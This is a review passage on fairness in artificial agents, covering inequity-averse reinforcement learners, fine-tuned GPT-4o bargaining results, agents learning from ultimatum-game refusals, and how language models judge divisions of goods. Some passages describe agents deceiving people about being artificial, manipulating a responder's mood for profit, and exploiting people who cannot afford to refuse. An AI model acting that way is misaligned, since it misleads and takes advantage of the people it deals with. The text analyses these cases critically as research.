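All the agents in the 2008 experiments had the same utility function. In a real market or network, an agent will also meet agents designed by other people, some of which may try to exploit it. De Jong and Tuyls (2010), in *Human-inspired computational fairness*, therefore added sanctions that can make it in even a selfish agent's interest to act fairly. They took two from studies of human behaviour: giving up some of one's own reward to reduce an unfair partner's, and refusing to deal with that partner again.

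In one template, an agent judges whether a division is fair to it and decides whether to pay to punish another agent and whether to interact with that agent at all. An agent counts as exploited if its utility is lower than if it had stayed out of the interaction. The designer can set a tolerance, such as allowing 5 per cent of the agents to be exploited before the interaction counts as unfair.

Suppose two agents can each put 10 units into a common pot, which grows by half before they share it equally. If only one contributes, it loses 2.5 and the other gains 7.5, a gap of 10. With the 2008 weights, the contributor's utility is −2.5 − 0.6 × 10 = −8.5, so it counts as exploited. If it can pay 1 unit to reduce the other's gain by 3, its utility rises by 0.2. The free rider then gains only 4.5, less than the 5 it would have earned by contributing.

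Joint contribution also maximises the Nash product here, because it gives 5 × 5 = 25 and every other outcome gives zero once losses count as zero. De Jong and Tuyls object that the Nash product helps only if every agent is willing and able to maximise it. Their sanctions work without that assumption, but the agents must know one another's rewards and have a strong enough punishment. If the same payment took only 2 units from the free rider, the contributor would lose utility by punishing, and free riding would still be profitable.

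### Rewards that arrive at different times

In the games so far, each round ends with one payoff, but in many tasks rewards arrive at different times and an action affects what is available later. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, again including Karl Tuyls, adapted the Fehr-Schmidt function to such tasks. Their agents used reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. Each agent played a simple video game, with a neural network choosing its moves based on a partial view of the map.

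Comparing rewards step by step would penalise agents for taking turns, so Hughes and colleagues gave each agent a running score in which old rewards fade:

eᵢ(t) = d × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here r is the reward at step t, and d, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old rewards fade. The agent then learns from its own new reward minus the usual two penalties, calculated from the running scores of all N agents:

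uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − [αᵢ / (N − 1)] × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − [βᵢ / (N − 1)] × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

If d is 0.9 and one agent eats an apple at the first step and another eats one at the second, their scores at the second step are 0.9 and 1. The gap is 0.1, whereas comparing only the rewards from the second step would give a gap of 1.

Five agents played each of two games, in which every apple was worth 1 point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody removes waste from a river away from the orchard, and an agent cannot eat while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers if the agents eat all its apples. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

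The two penalties helped in different games. In Cleanup, the penalty for having more worked well. When all five agents had it, two of them came to clean regularly, since this gave the others more apples and so reduced the penalty. The penalty for having less did not help, because fining an agent that doesn't clean does not teach it to clean.

In Harvest, the penalty for having less was much more effective, and one agent with it was enough. That agent fined others that ate too fast, which taught them to hold back, but the fines took away a large part of what the group had gained. The penalty for having more helped only a little, because the gaps between agents changed quickly with the positions of the apples and were a poor signal of overeating.

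Hughes and colleagues argue that the penalties work as an early warning. A selfish learner has trouble connecting an apple it eats now with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later, but a penalty for inequality arrives almost at once. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. This supports their explanation, but it also means the penalties may help for reasons unrelated to fairness, since any other prompt signal of overeating might have worked as well.

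The best results came from an alpha of 5 and a beta of 0.05. These values can't be compared directly with the average human estimates in Nunnari and Pozzi's review, 0.467 for alpha and 0.331 for beta, because they are on a different scale. With a d of 0.9, a lead of one apple adds up to a total of 10 over the following steps, so a beta of 0.05 is equivalent to about 0.5 in a game with one payoff. The equivalent alpha would be 50, far above any human average.

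Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can easily exploit agents that have only the penalty for having more, which is why almost the whole group needs that penalty. They also note that the designer must choose how many agents get each penalty.

### Fine-tuning a language model on computed choices

Those agents learned only from their rewards. A language model already has tendencies from its earlier training, and a designer who wants it to follow a utility function has to change them. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tried this with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired answers.

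They made two versions of the model. One was to maximise its own expected payoff. The other was to follow a function by Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, based on Kant's idea that people should act on rules they could want everyone to follow:

U = (1 − κ) × (own expected payoff against the other player) + κ × (own expected payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

Lu and colleagues set κ (kappa) at 0.5. Unlike inequity aversion, this function includes no payoff but the player's own.

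The researchers trained each version on 400 examples of one game, the sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the first player chooses whether to cooperate or defect and the second sees that choice before making their own. In one example, both get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 34 and the other gets 90. The researchers set each version's expectations of the other player to the average beliefs of participants in an experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Alger. On average, those participants expected 28 per cent of second players to cooperate if the first player cooperated, and 11 per cent to cooperate if the first player defected.

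A selfish first player should cooperate here, because cooperating gives 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2, while defecting gives 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7. A selfish second player should always defect. Under the Kantian function, the second player should instead return cooperation. Cooperating first and returning cooperation is worth 65.3, compared with 56.6 for cooperating first and never returning it, since two players who never returned it would average only 62. Each training example contained such a calculation and its answer.

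Fine-tuning worked fairly well in the game it covered. The selfish version never cooperated as second player, whereas the original GPT-4o nearly always repaid cooperation. The Kantian version repaid it in 89 per cent of cases. In the ultimatum game, which was not in the training data, the results were much stranger. The proposer could offer half of 100 points or a fixed smaller amount, and a refusal left both players with 10. The table gives the rates at which responders accepted the smaller amount:

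| Offer | People | Original GPT-4o | Selfish version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 35 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 30 | 96% | 100% | 96% | 66% |
| 25 | 90% | 100% | 24% | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 15 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

A selfish responder should accept 15 points, because refusing leaves only 10. Accepting also scores higher under the Kantian function, since refusing lowers the first part and cannot raise the second. Yet both versions refused low offers far more often than people did. Lu and colleagues describe the selfish version as maximising its payoff in most situations, but its refusals do not fit that description. The model may have learned partly to give the uncooperative answer without comparing the payoffs, because defecting was the correct answer for a selfish second player in all 400 training examples.

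A simple prompt came closer to selfish play in this respect than fine-tuning did. When Lu and colleagues told the original model to be self-interested, it accepted 95 per cent of the smaller offers, compared with 56 per cent for the fine-tuned version. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini accepted all of them without any special instruction. The wording around the task also mattered. The Kantian version's acceptance rate for offers of 15 rose from 2 to 78 per cent without a description of the agent's identity, although Lu and colleagues conclude that such cues have little effect.

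The models' stated beliefs often did not match their actions. The original GPT-4o cooperated as first player in 97 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas but put the chance that others would do so at 53 per cent. For people, the figures were 30 and 33 per cent. The selfish version always cooperated as first player, even though in one game its stated beliefs implied an expected payoff of 27.5 from cooperating and 50.3 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too many cases in which a selfish first player should cooperate.

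An agent's beliefs can also be consistent with its actions and still be wrong. In the ultimatum game, the selfish version always offered an even split, which was consistent with its belief that only 31 per cent of responders would accept 15. But 81 per cent of the people in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment accepted that offer. A proposer facing them would earn an average of 0.81 × 85 + 0.19 × 10 = 70.8 by offering 15, compared with 50 from an even split.

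Lu and colleagues then had pairs of agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47, and two firms acting as a monopoly would charge 1.93. With a prompt about long-run profit, pairs of original GPT-4o agents charged 1.84 on average, selfish pairs 1.73 and Kantian pairs 1.64. With a prompt that mentioned the gains from undercutting, the averages were 1.53, 1.48 and 1.44, respectively. Each average comes from only three runs.

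The Kantian function implies high prices, although the paper presents the low Kantian prices as consistent with it. A seller who asks what would happen if the rival charged the same price has a reason to charge more, because both sellers profit from high prices. With a κ of 0.5 and the paper's demand formula, two Kantian sellers in a single round would charge about 1.71, well above the competitive price. Fine-tuning changed how the model set prices, but the change cannot be attributed to the function.

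### Choices the designer makes in advance

In all three projects, the designers had to fix several things before any agent made a choice:

| | De Jong and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Alpha 0.6 and beta 0.3 for all | Alpha, beta, the fading rate and the mix of agents | κ of 0.5 and fixed beliefs about the other player |
| Comparison group | Everyone in the game | All five agents | No comparison of payoffs; one other player |
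| Payoff measure | Amount received in one round | Fading total of apples minus fines | Points in the game |

A wrong weight can reduce an agent's earnings even when the agent learns perfectly. The 2008 proposer learned the threshold of a single type of responder and offered about 28 per cent. If it faced the mixture of people that Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999, 60 per cent of them would accept, and it would earn about 43 out of 100 on average. An offer of one third would earn it 60. When nobody can refuse the agent's division, moving beta from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the best division from keeping everything to an even split, and estimates of people's beta are far too imprecise to settle that choice.

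In Hughes's games, the choice of penalty can matter more than its exact size. If a designer gave the agents in Cleanup only the penalty for having less, they would not clean any more than they would without it. For Lu's agents, the assumed beliefs can matter more than κ. In the training example above, any κ over about 0.07 makes repaying cooperation the right answer, but the right answer for the selfish first player changes if the assumed chance of repayment falls from 28 to 20 per cent.

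Adding someone to the comparison group can reverse an agent's decision. If an agent with the 2008 weights gets 25 and its partner gets 75, its utility is 25 − 0.6 × 50 = −5, so it refuses. If the designer also counts a bystander who receives nothing either way, the utility becomes 25 − 0.3 × 50 − 0.15 × 25 = 6.25, so the agent accepts. The decision changes because adding the bystander halves the weight on the gap between the agent and its partner.

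The payoff measure determines which inequalities the agent can detect. In Cleanup, the running score includes apples and fines but not the work of cleaning, so two agents with equal scores count as equal even if one has spent most of the game cleaning the river. If past payoffs fade from the score too quickly, ordinary turn-taking looks unequal. If they fade too slowly, the agent is still penalised for gaps from long ago. In Lu's pricing task, the payoff is the seller's profit, so what customers pay counts only as income. A designer who wanted fair prices would have to include the customers' losses and decide how much weight to give a customer's dollar relative to a seller's.

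## Agents that learn fairness from how people respond

A designer who writes alpha and beta into an agent decides in advance how much inequality should matter. Alternatively, the designer can let the agent make offers and reward it according to people's answers. When people refuse low offers, the agent learns which divisions they accept, without anyone having to write a formula for fairness.

### Moral gridworlds

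The philosopher Julia Haas developed this idea in 2020 under the name "moral gridworlds". A gridworld is a simple simulated environment, usually a board of squares, in which an agent learns by moving around and collecting rewards. Haas's *Passing the Moral Turing Test* describes one in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing, using a game from behavioural economics. A minimal version might have eleven squares in a row, one for each whole-dollar offer from 0 to 10 dollars. The agent walks to a square, a responder accepts or refuses that offer, and the agent collects either the remaining money or nothing. If responders refuse 2 dollars in most games and almost always accept 4, the agent earns more on the 4-dollar square and learns to prefer it.

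Haas argues that an agent can learn fairness from the ultimatum game if the game tracks fairness, even if it does not explain it, because the agent needs only a benchmark of human behaviour. This is reasonable as long as the agent is used in conditions like those it was trained in. In other conditions, the agent can make mistakes because it lacks an explanation of the behaviour. For example, responders refuse the same 8/2 offer much more often when the proposer could have offered an even split, so an agent that had learned only one refusal rate would apply it in situations where it is wrong.

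Haas prefers learning to written rules partly because of her view of the mind. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help in designing moral AI*, she holds that minds constantly assign value to things, including abstract ones such as equality and justice. Reinforcement learning also works by assigning value, so it could in principle extend to moral questions. She also favours multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives the agent separate rewards for separate goals. She thinks its advantage over a trade-off fixed in advance may grow if the agent has to weigh honesty as well as money and fairness. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi add the practical argument that constraints based on any one type of morality are extremely hard to define and can create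 risks of their own.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz objected in 2017 that simple models of behaviour leave out much of what people consider when they judge an action, including what happened earlier and what would have happened otherwise. For example, if a proposer promises half and then offers 40 per cent, the responder may accept and still have been wronged, which the record of acceptances would not show. Like Kim and colleagues, they recommend combining learning with explicit principles.

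Haas's proposal is theoretical, and the agent's goals depend on where the reward for fair dealing comes from. If it comes only from responders accepting offers, the agent's only goal is profit, and refusals matter only because they reduce it.

### Training against a simulated responder

An agent that learns by trial and error may need thousands of games, which is slow and expensive with real people. In *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) replaced the people with a computer model of a responder. The simulated responder uses a few random samples to estimate the difference in utility between each offer and what it expected to get, and accepts if the estimate is positive. It gives losses more weight than gains. Negative emotions increase that extra weight and positive emotions reduce it.

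The proposer could offer any multiple of 10 per cent, from nothing to the whole sum. It learned by a standard method called Thompson sampling:

1. For each possible offer, the agent counts how often the responder has accepted it (S) and refused it (F).
2. It draws a random guess at the chance of acceptance from a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, which is wide when the agent has little experience of the offer and narrows as experience accumulates.
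3. It multiplies each guess by the utility of the money it would keep, and makes the offer with the highest product.
4. It records the answer and starts again.

Suppose the agent has offered 20 per cent five times and 40 per cent five times, and the responder accepted the first offer once and the second every time. The agent's guesses of the chance of acceptance then average 2/7 for the first offer and 6/7 for the second. If utility is the percentage of the money the agent keeps, 80 or 60, then the guess multiplied by the utility averages about 23 for the first offer and 51 for the second. The agent will therefore usually offer 40 per cent, but sometimes it will draw a high guess for 20 per cent and try that again.

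Nobandegani and colleagues ran ten such agents against each kind of responder. With a responder in a neutral state, the agents settled on an even split within 10,000 rounds. In runs of 100,000 rounds, they came to offer 60 per cent to a responder with negative emotions and 40 per cent to one with positive emotions.

The paper presents the even split as fair behaviour that emerges from experience, but the agents abandoned it as soon as a different offer paid better. They had apparently learned which offer paid best. Two people with the same claim to the money would get different shares if one was in a better mood. Experimenters often induce moods with a film clip, and an agent could do the same. By the paper's figures, cheering up an upset responder before making an offer would raise the agent's share from 40 to 60 per cent.

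The offer of 60 per cent also goes beyond the human evidence in the paper, which shows that upset people refuse *low* offers more often. If utility is proportional to money, offering 60 is more profitable than offering 50 only when the responder is at least a fifth less likely to accept 50 than 60. In ordinary experiments, people almost always accept an even split. Establishing whether upset people refuse it that often would take an experiment with them, and this training involved no people.

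### Tolerated offers and fair offers

The same problem arises even when emotions play no part. Suppose an agent has 100 dollars to divide in separate games with Joel and Mara. Joel, who has a dental bill to pay, accepts any offer of at least 20 dollars. Mara refuses anything below 40. An agent rewarded for the money it keeps will learn to offer Joel 20 dollars and Mara 40.

That agent has learned what Joel and Mara will each tolerate, but not what they consider fair. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, Joel's threshold of 20 per cent corresponds to an alpha of 1/3 and Mara's threshold of 40 per cent to an alpha of 2. Both measure unfairness from an equal split, and they differ only in how much money they will give up to reject an unequal one. Joel accepts less because he needs the money. A rule of division by need would give him more than Mara for that reason, but the agent gives him less.

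More accurate learning makes this worse. If the agent cannot tell Mara and Joel apart and meets them equally often, an offer of 20 succeeds half the time and earns it 40 dollars on average, while an offer of 40 always succeeds and earns it 60. It therefore offers 40 to both, so Mara's refusals protect Joel as well. Once the agent can identify Joel, it can offer him 20 without risking a refusal from Mara.

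A different reward or different data can change the result:

| What the agent is rewarded for | Offer to Joel | Offer to Mara | Agent's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, with each threshold known | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| Profit, without knowing who is who | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Profit minus 0.6 times its lead | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Matching what both judge fair for others | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Hiding people's identities from the agent is the simplest change, but it fails if more than three quarters of responders are like Joel. The most profitable offer to make to everyone would then be 20, so Joel would again get 20 and Mara would get nothing.

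A designer can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to how much more it gets than the responder, as in the Fehr-Schmidt function. If the penalty's weight is above one half, an even split is the agent's best offer for any mix of responders. However, the fairness then comes from the designer, and the agent learns from people's responses only which offers they will accept.

In the last row, the designer instead asks Joel and Mara, or people with no stake in the money, how two strangers should divide it, and rewards the agent for matching their answers. The table assumes that both say half. Unlike acceptance data, such judgements separate what people think is right from what they can afford to refuse. But outside judges disagree about which inputs should count, as the Norwegian and American judges did, and someone who has received low offers for years may come to call them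 fair. Even so, these judgements are better evidence about fairness than a list of accepted deals. Acceptance data fail completely when the other person has no power to refuse, because the most profitable offer is then zero.

### People who refuse in order to teach

Responders can also change what the agent learns. If Joel knows that the agent is learning from him, he can refuse 20 dollars now in the hope of being offered 40 in the next game, which would make up for his loss. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested whether people would do this for their own later gain and whether they would do it for strangers.

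The participants played 24 rounds as responders, with 10 dollars to divide in each. Offers ranged from 1 to 6 dollars, and half supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 people that their answers would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. A control group of 103 people heard nothing about training. The people who thought they were training an AI refused offers of 1 to 3 dollars more often than the control group, but the groups did not differ on offers of 4 to 6 dollars.

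This could have been an investment in their own later earnings, so the second experiment added a group whose AI would face only other people:

| Group | Participants | Who would meet the trained AI | Refusals of 1 to 3 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for self | 127 | The participant | More than control |
| Training for others | 107 | Other participants | More than control |
| Control | 101 | No training mentioned | Baseline |

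Trainers still refused more offers than the control group when they could not benefit, and the two training groups did not differ significantly. Judging by the test statistics, trainers and the control group differed by about a third of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about two thirds in the second. In the second experiment, trainers also refused more of the offers the researchers had classed as fair, apparently because they refused more $4 offers.

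Participants gave up real money when they refused an offer, but very little. The researchers picked one of the 24 rounds at random and paid participants 5 per cent of what they had earned in it. Refusing 3 dollars therefore cost at most 15 cents, and less than one cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less willing to teach when more money is at stake. That seems likely, since refusals in the Indian villages almost vanished at the largest sums.

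The refusals may also have other explanations. The training groups saw a picture of a webcam in each round and the control group did not, so some people may have behaved better because they felt watched. A further group that saw the webcam but heard nothing about training would have tested this. People who trained an AI for others may also have hoped that others would return the favour. The researchers never said how the AI would learn, either. Someone who pictured an AI that maximises its own earnings had a reason to punish low offers, while someone who pictured one that copies people might have wanted to set an example.

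Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no significant difference in either experiment. This conflicts with the study by Sanfey's team, in which people accepted low offers more readily from a computer than from a person. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their online participants, who saw only a plain outline of each partner, may have reacted less emotionally than people in a laboratory.

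The main consequence for a designer is that people who know they are training an agent give different data from people who don't. Their data will be misleading if the designer wants to predict ordinary refusals. They may be more useful for learning what standard people would like an agent to follow, because someone who refuses an offer to teach the agent is partly showing how they want it to behave. Refusing still costs money, however. With higher stakes, Joel could afford it less easily than Mara, and the agent would again learn more from people who can do without the deal.

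People also will not always teach agents to be fair. Treiman and colleagues note that in 2016 Twitter users deliberately trained Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and sexist messages, and the company shut the account down within 16 hours.

### Models of mixed populations

People also learn how to bargain from one another. Several researchers have used mathematical models, rather than observations of people dealing with machines, to study what happens when a few artificial agents join a population that learns this way. The "humans" in these models are simulated players who tend to copy whoever earns more and have no dislike of inequality or sense of what is right.

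*Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019) begins with an experiment on 400 people, with no artificial agents. One person offered part of a sum to the rest of the group, who would share it equally if enough of them accepted. People offered more when a refusal was more likely to block the deal. In groups of ten, the average offer was 26.5 per cent of the sum when one acceptance was enough and 35.4 per cent when all nine responders had to accept. In groups of five, it rose from 27.9 to 32.8 per cent.

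The team then built a model of 100 players in groups of ten, who offered either 60 or 10 per cent to the rest of their group. When an offer needed half the group to accept it, most players ended up making and accepting low offers. But when 10 per cent of the population were fixed agents that always made high offers and refused low ones, more than 80 per cent of players behaved like them in the long run. The agents gave other players an example to copy and made low offers fail more often.

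Those agents both made and received offers. In many real settings the roles are fixed, as they are between an employer and a job applicant. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, modelled 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers who never swap roles. An offer is either half of the sum or a tenth. A player compares earnings with another player in the same role and copies that player with the probability

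1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in earnings))

Here β measures how strongly earnings influence copying and is unrelated to the Fehr-Schmidt beta. If the other player earns 0.1 more, the probability of copying them is barely above one half when β is 0.1 and almost 1 when β is 100.

Song and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. Generous proposers always offer half, strict receivers refuse anything less, and "discriminatory" proposers offer half only to receivers who would refuse a tenth. When β was 100, generous proposers had no effect, because offering everyone half gives human receivers no reason to become stricter. Strict receivers made the whole population fair in the long run if there were at least 58 of them, because they make low offers fail. About 8 discriminatory proposers had the same effect.

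A discriminatory proposer treats people the way the profit-seeking agent treated Joel and Mara. When receivers copy whoever earns more, this unequal treatment spreads higher demands, because tolerant receivers see that strict ones earn more. Joel would eventually learn to refuse 20 dollars, but only after accepting low offers for some time. The model also assumes that he can afford to refuse.

The figure of 8 agents describes which strategies the population uses most over the very long run, when players occasionally change strategy at random. It does not show how quickly fairness would arrive. Suppose every human starts by offering and accepting a tenth. With 8 discriminatory proposers, a tolerant receiver earns 0.10 on average and a strict one earns 0.5 × 8/108 = 0.037, so copying higher earners at first favors tolerance. By the paper's payoff formula, strict receivers earn more only when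 there are more than 25 such agents. Low offers also remain more profitable than fair ones until there are 80 strict receivers.

The results with discriminatory proposers also depend more on the details of the game. Song and colleagues found that the population became almost completely fair in about half of the combinations of settings they tried with these proposers, compared with about 88 per cent for the unconditional agents, although the combinations for unconditional agents included up to 100 agents in each role. The paper also assumes that discriminatory proposers know every receiver's threshold perfectly.

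In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023), players can choose any offer and any threshold, and can play both roles. The agents estimate each person's threshold and offer that amount. As responders, the agents are more likely to accept higher offers. A person therefore gains from demanding more of an agent and, up to a point, from offering it more.

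With agents in about a tenth of interactions, the model had three possible results, depending on where people started. In one, people became fairer to everybody, and in another they remained as selfish as they would have been without the agents. In the third, people made fair deals with agents but no deals with each other. For example, everyone might offer 37 per cent and insist on 50. The agents usually accept 37 and offer 50, so people do well with them, but every offer between two people fails. This happens because people's demands have risen faster than their offers. They are not choosing to treat one another worse, since in this version they cannot tell who is an agent. The third result disappeared when the designers made the agents stricter, so that they accepted an even split only half of the time.

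Cimpeanu and Stewart also asked when an agent earns more by revealing that it is artificial. In the ultimatum game, revealing this was often better, provided that it helped the agent estimate thresholds and did not change people's behaviour too much. In a second game, in which players repeatedly choose whether to give up some of their own payoff to help each other, deception usually made it easier for the agent to encourage cooperation. An agent rewarded only for earnings or cooperation would therefore learn to hide that it is artificial whenever doing so increased its reward.

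## How language models divide and judge divisions

A user can describe a division problem to a language model in words and ask for a decision, without training the model on that problem. The model's tendencies then come from its earlier training, and nobody has set an alpha or a beta for it. Researchers have to infer these tendencies from its responses, mostly using the same games that economists give to people.

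### Putting a game to a language model

To test how a language model divides money, a researcher writes the rules of a game into a prompt. The researcher might write that the model has 10 dollars, that option A is to split the money evenly, that option B is to keep 8 dollars, and that the model must answer with one letter. The researcher then sends the prompt many times and counts how often the model picks each option.

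Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show how to get more out of such a prompt. Before a language model writes a word or letter, it computes a score for every possible one and turns the scores into probabilities. If A and B are the only possible answers and have the scores u(A) and u(B), then

P(A) = exp(u(A)/τ) / [exp(u(A)/τ) + exp(u(B)/τ)]

where τ (tau) is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Economists have long used the same formula to infer people's preferences from their choices, but they have to estimate the scores. With an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, a researcher can simply read them.

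Suppose the even split scores 1 point more than keeping 8 dollars. The model then picks the even split 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and always at 0. A model that picks the even split every time at temperature 0 could therefore have a strong tendency towards it or a very slight one. Buchanan and Foster applied their method to investments, so their results concern attitudes to risk, not fairness. All twelve models they tested were risk averse, to varying degrees.

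A model receives no money whichever option it picks. This would be a serious flaw in an experiment with people, who are more generous in dictator games when the money is hypothetical. A model loses nothing by giving away 5 dollars, so the gift is not evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices. The choice can still help predict what an agent built on that model will do, because the agent will have nothing to lose in real use either. The accuracy of the prediction depends on how closely the test resembles the real task.

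Models have also probably been trained on text about the games. A later version of John Horton's *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) tested several models on choices from Charness and Rabin's 2002 experiment and noted that the models had almost certainly been trained on the original paper. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model tended to choose the larger total payoff, while Llama 3 70B chose more selfishly. Memorization of the published results would not easily explain this difference.

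### Judging one's own share

Han and colleagues compared models with people on identical questions. They took the 150 online participants who had each judged ten divisions of pirate treasure, and had every model stand in for each of them in turn. The model saw the same ten questions in the same order, along with its own earlier answers, and so gave 1,500 answers in all. The questions came in five versions:

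| Version | Bundles shown | Values shown | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own only | Own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | Everyone's | Own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | Everyone's | Own | Keep your share or swap? |
| 4 | Everyone's | Own and others' | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | Everyone's | Own and others' | Keep your share or swap? |

In one example of the second version, the pirate values the whole treasure at 241 dollars and receives a bundle worth 58. The division fails the fair-share guarantee because a quarter of the total would be 60.25 dollars, and it fails envy-freeness because the pirate values two of the other bundles at 73 and 93. Both failures are small enough that some people would still consider the division acceptable.

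The models' answers matched those of individual participants in 55 to 67 per cent of cases. Phi-4-14B, a small open model, had the highest rate and DeepSeek-R1 the lowest. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, reached 61 per cent. No model could have reached 100 per cent, because participants disagreed. If three of four people accept a share, a single fixed answer can match at most 75 per cent of them. Han and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model's most frequent answer to a question matched the most common human answer, which gave 60 to 82 per cent.

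The lower figures are still poor. Across the five main kinds of division, people judged about 56 per cent fair, so a program that always answered "fair" would have matched their verdicts about as often as DeepSeek-R1 did.

Many of the disagreements arose because the models were stricter. The table gives the percentage of divisions that people and four of the models judged fair, counting a decision not to swap as a judgement that the share was fair:

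| Standard that the division met | People | Phi-4-14B | DeepSeek-70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81 | 97 | 82 | 96 | 100 |
| Fair-share guarantee | 66 | 64 | 58 | 48 | 47 |
| Maximin share | 46 | 19 | 42 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fair share up to one good | 48 | 21 | 42 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Envy-free up to one good | 39 | 22 | 34 | 5 | 4 |

People and models ranked the standards in roughly the same order, but people were far more willing than models to accept an approximation. The exception was DeepSeek-70B, whose rates did not differ significantly from people's. The models' strictness can prevent agreement when goods are indivisible. No complete division of the car, the piano and the clock between Ann and Ben was envy-free, so an agent that insisted on envy-freeness for Ben would block every agreement that gave Ann the car, including ones Ben would have accepted.

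Han and colleagues describe the models as more uniform than people, as if each applied a fixed rule. Part of this uniformity comes from the study's design, because 150 runs of one model at temperature 0 can differ only if the questions or earlier answers differ, whereas 150 people also hold different views. But the design cannot explain all of it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra ran at temperature 1 and were among the most uniform.

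### Swaps that help someone else

The fifth version of the questions also tested generosity, because it showed the models what each swap would do to the other pirate. When a swap would benefit both, people made it in 47.5 per cent of cases and the models in 80 to 85 per cent. When a swap would help the other pirate but leave the chooser worse off, people made it in 17 per cent of cases. Six of the seven models never did, and Gemma 3 27B did so once.

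The models clearly did better than people on swaps that would help both pirates. The evidence on generosity is weaker, because people made only 7 generous swaps in 41 opportunities, and some of those may have come from participants who misread the numbers. Not all the models were more selfish than people. When a swap would help them and hurt the other pirate, people made it 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6-Terra 99 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 35 per cent.

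The question influenced which standard the models applied. Han and colleagues used another language model to label the main criterion in three models' written reasoning. When the models were shown only their own bundle, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they had to decide whether to swap, they mostly considered only their own payoff, unless the division was envy-free. The written reasoning may not be what produced the answers, but the pattern is plausible because being offered a swap prompts a model to look for a better bundle.

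### Training on human judgements

Han and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on 1,190 of the human answers to make their answers more like people's, and tested them on unseen scenarios. Phi-4-14B predicted more accurately whether people would find a share acceptable, but only because it now answered "yes" every time. People had said yes to about 73 per cent of such questions when they could see all the bundles, so a model can score well this way without distinguishing a good share from a bad one. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on the questions about swaps fell by more than 40 per cent.

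The likely cause is the data, which contained few examples, each giving one person's verdict on a question people disagree about. Buchanan and Foster had much more success when they fine-tuned a model towards a chosen attitude to risk, but their target was a formula with one correct answer for every menu. Reproducing a spread of opinion is harder, and rewarding a model for matching single answers does little to encourage it. Han and colleagues blame the size of the current datasets and do not conclude that fine-tuning cannot work.

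### Dividing work among others

These models are strict about their own shares, which seems hard to reconcile with how they behave as allocators. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models allocate work to twelve recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. In each of 63 simulations, the allocator handed out 50 mathematics and general-knowledge questions one at a time, and reassigned a question when the recipient got it wrong. The study treated receiving a question as a work opportunity, and therefore as a benefit.

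Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of questions each recipient received. The score for each simulation multiplied the two:

score = (1 − Gini) × efficiency

If an allocator divides the questions equally among six of the twelve recipients and gives the others none, the Gini coefficient is 0.5 and so is the fairness. Most of the models scored close to this, as the following selection illustrates:

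| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.444 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of the most efficient so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |

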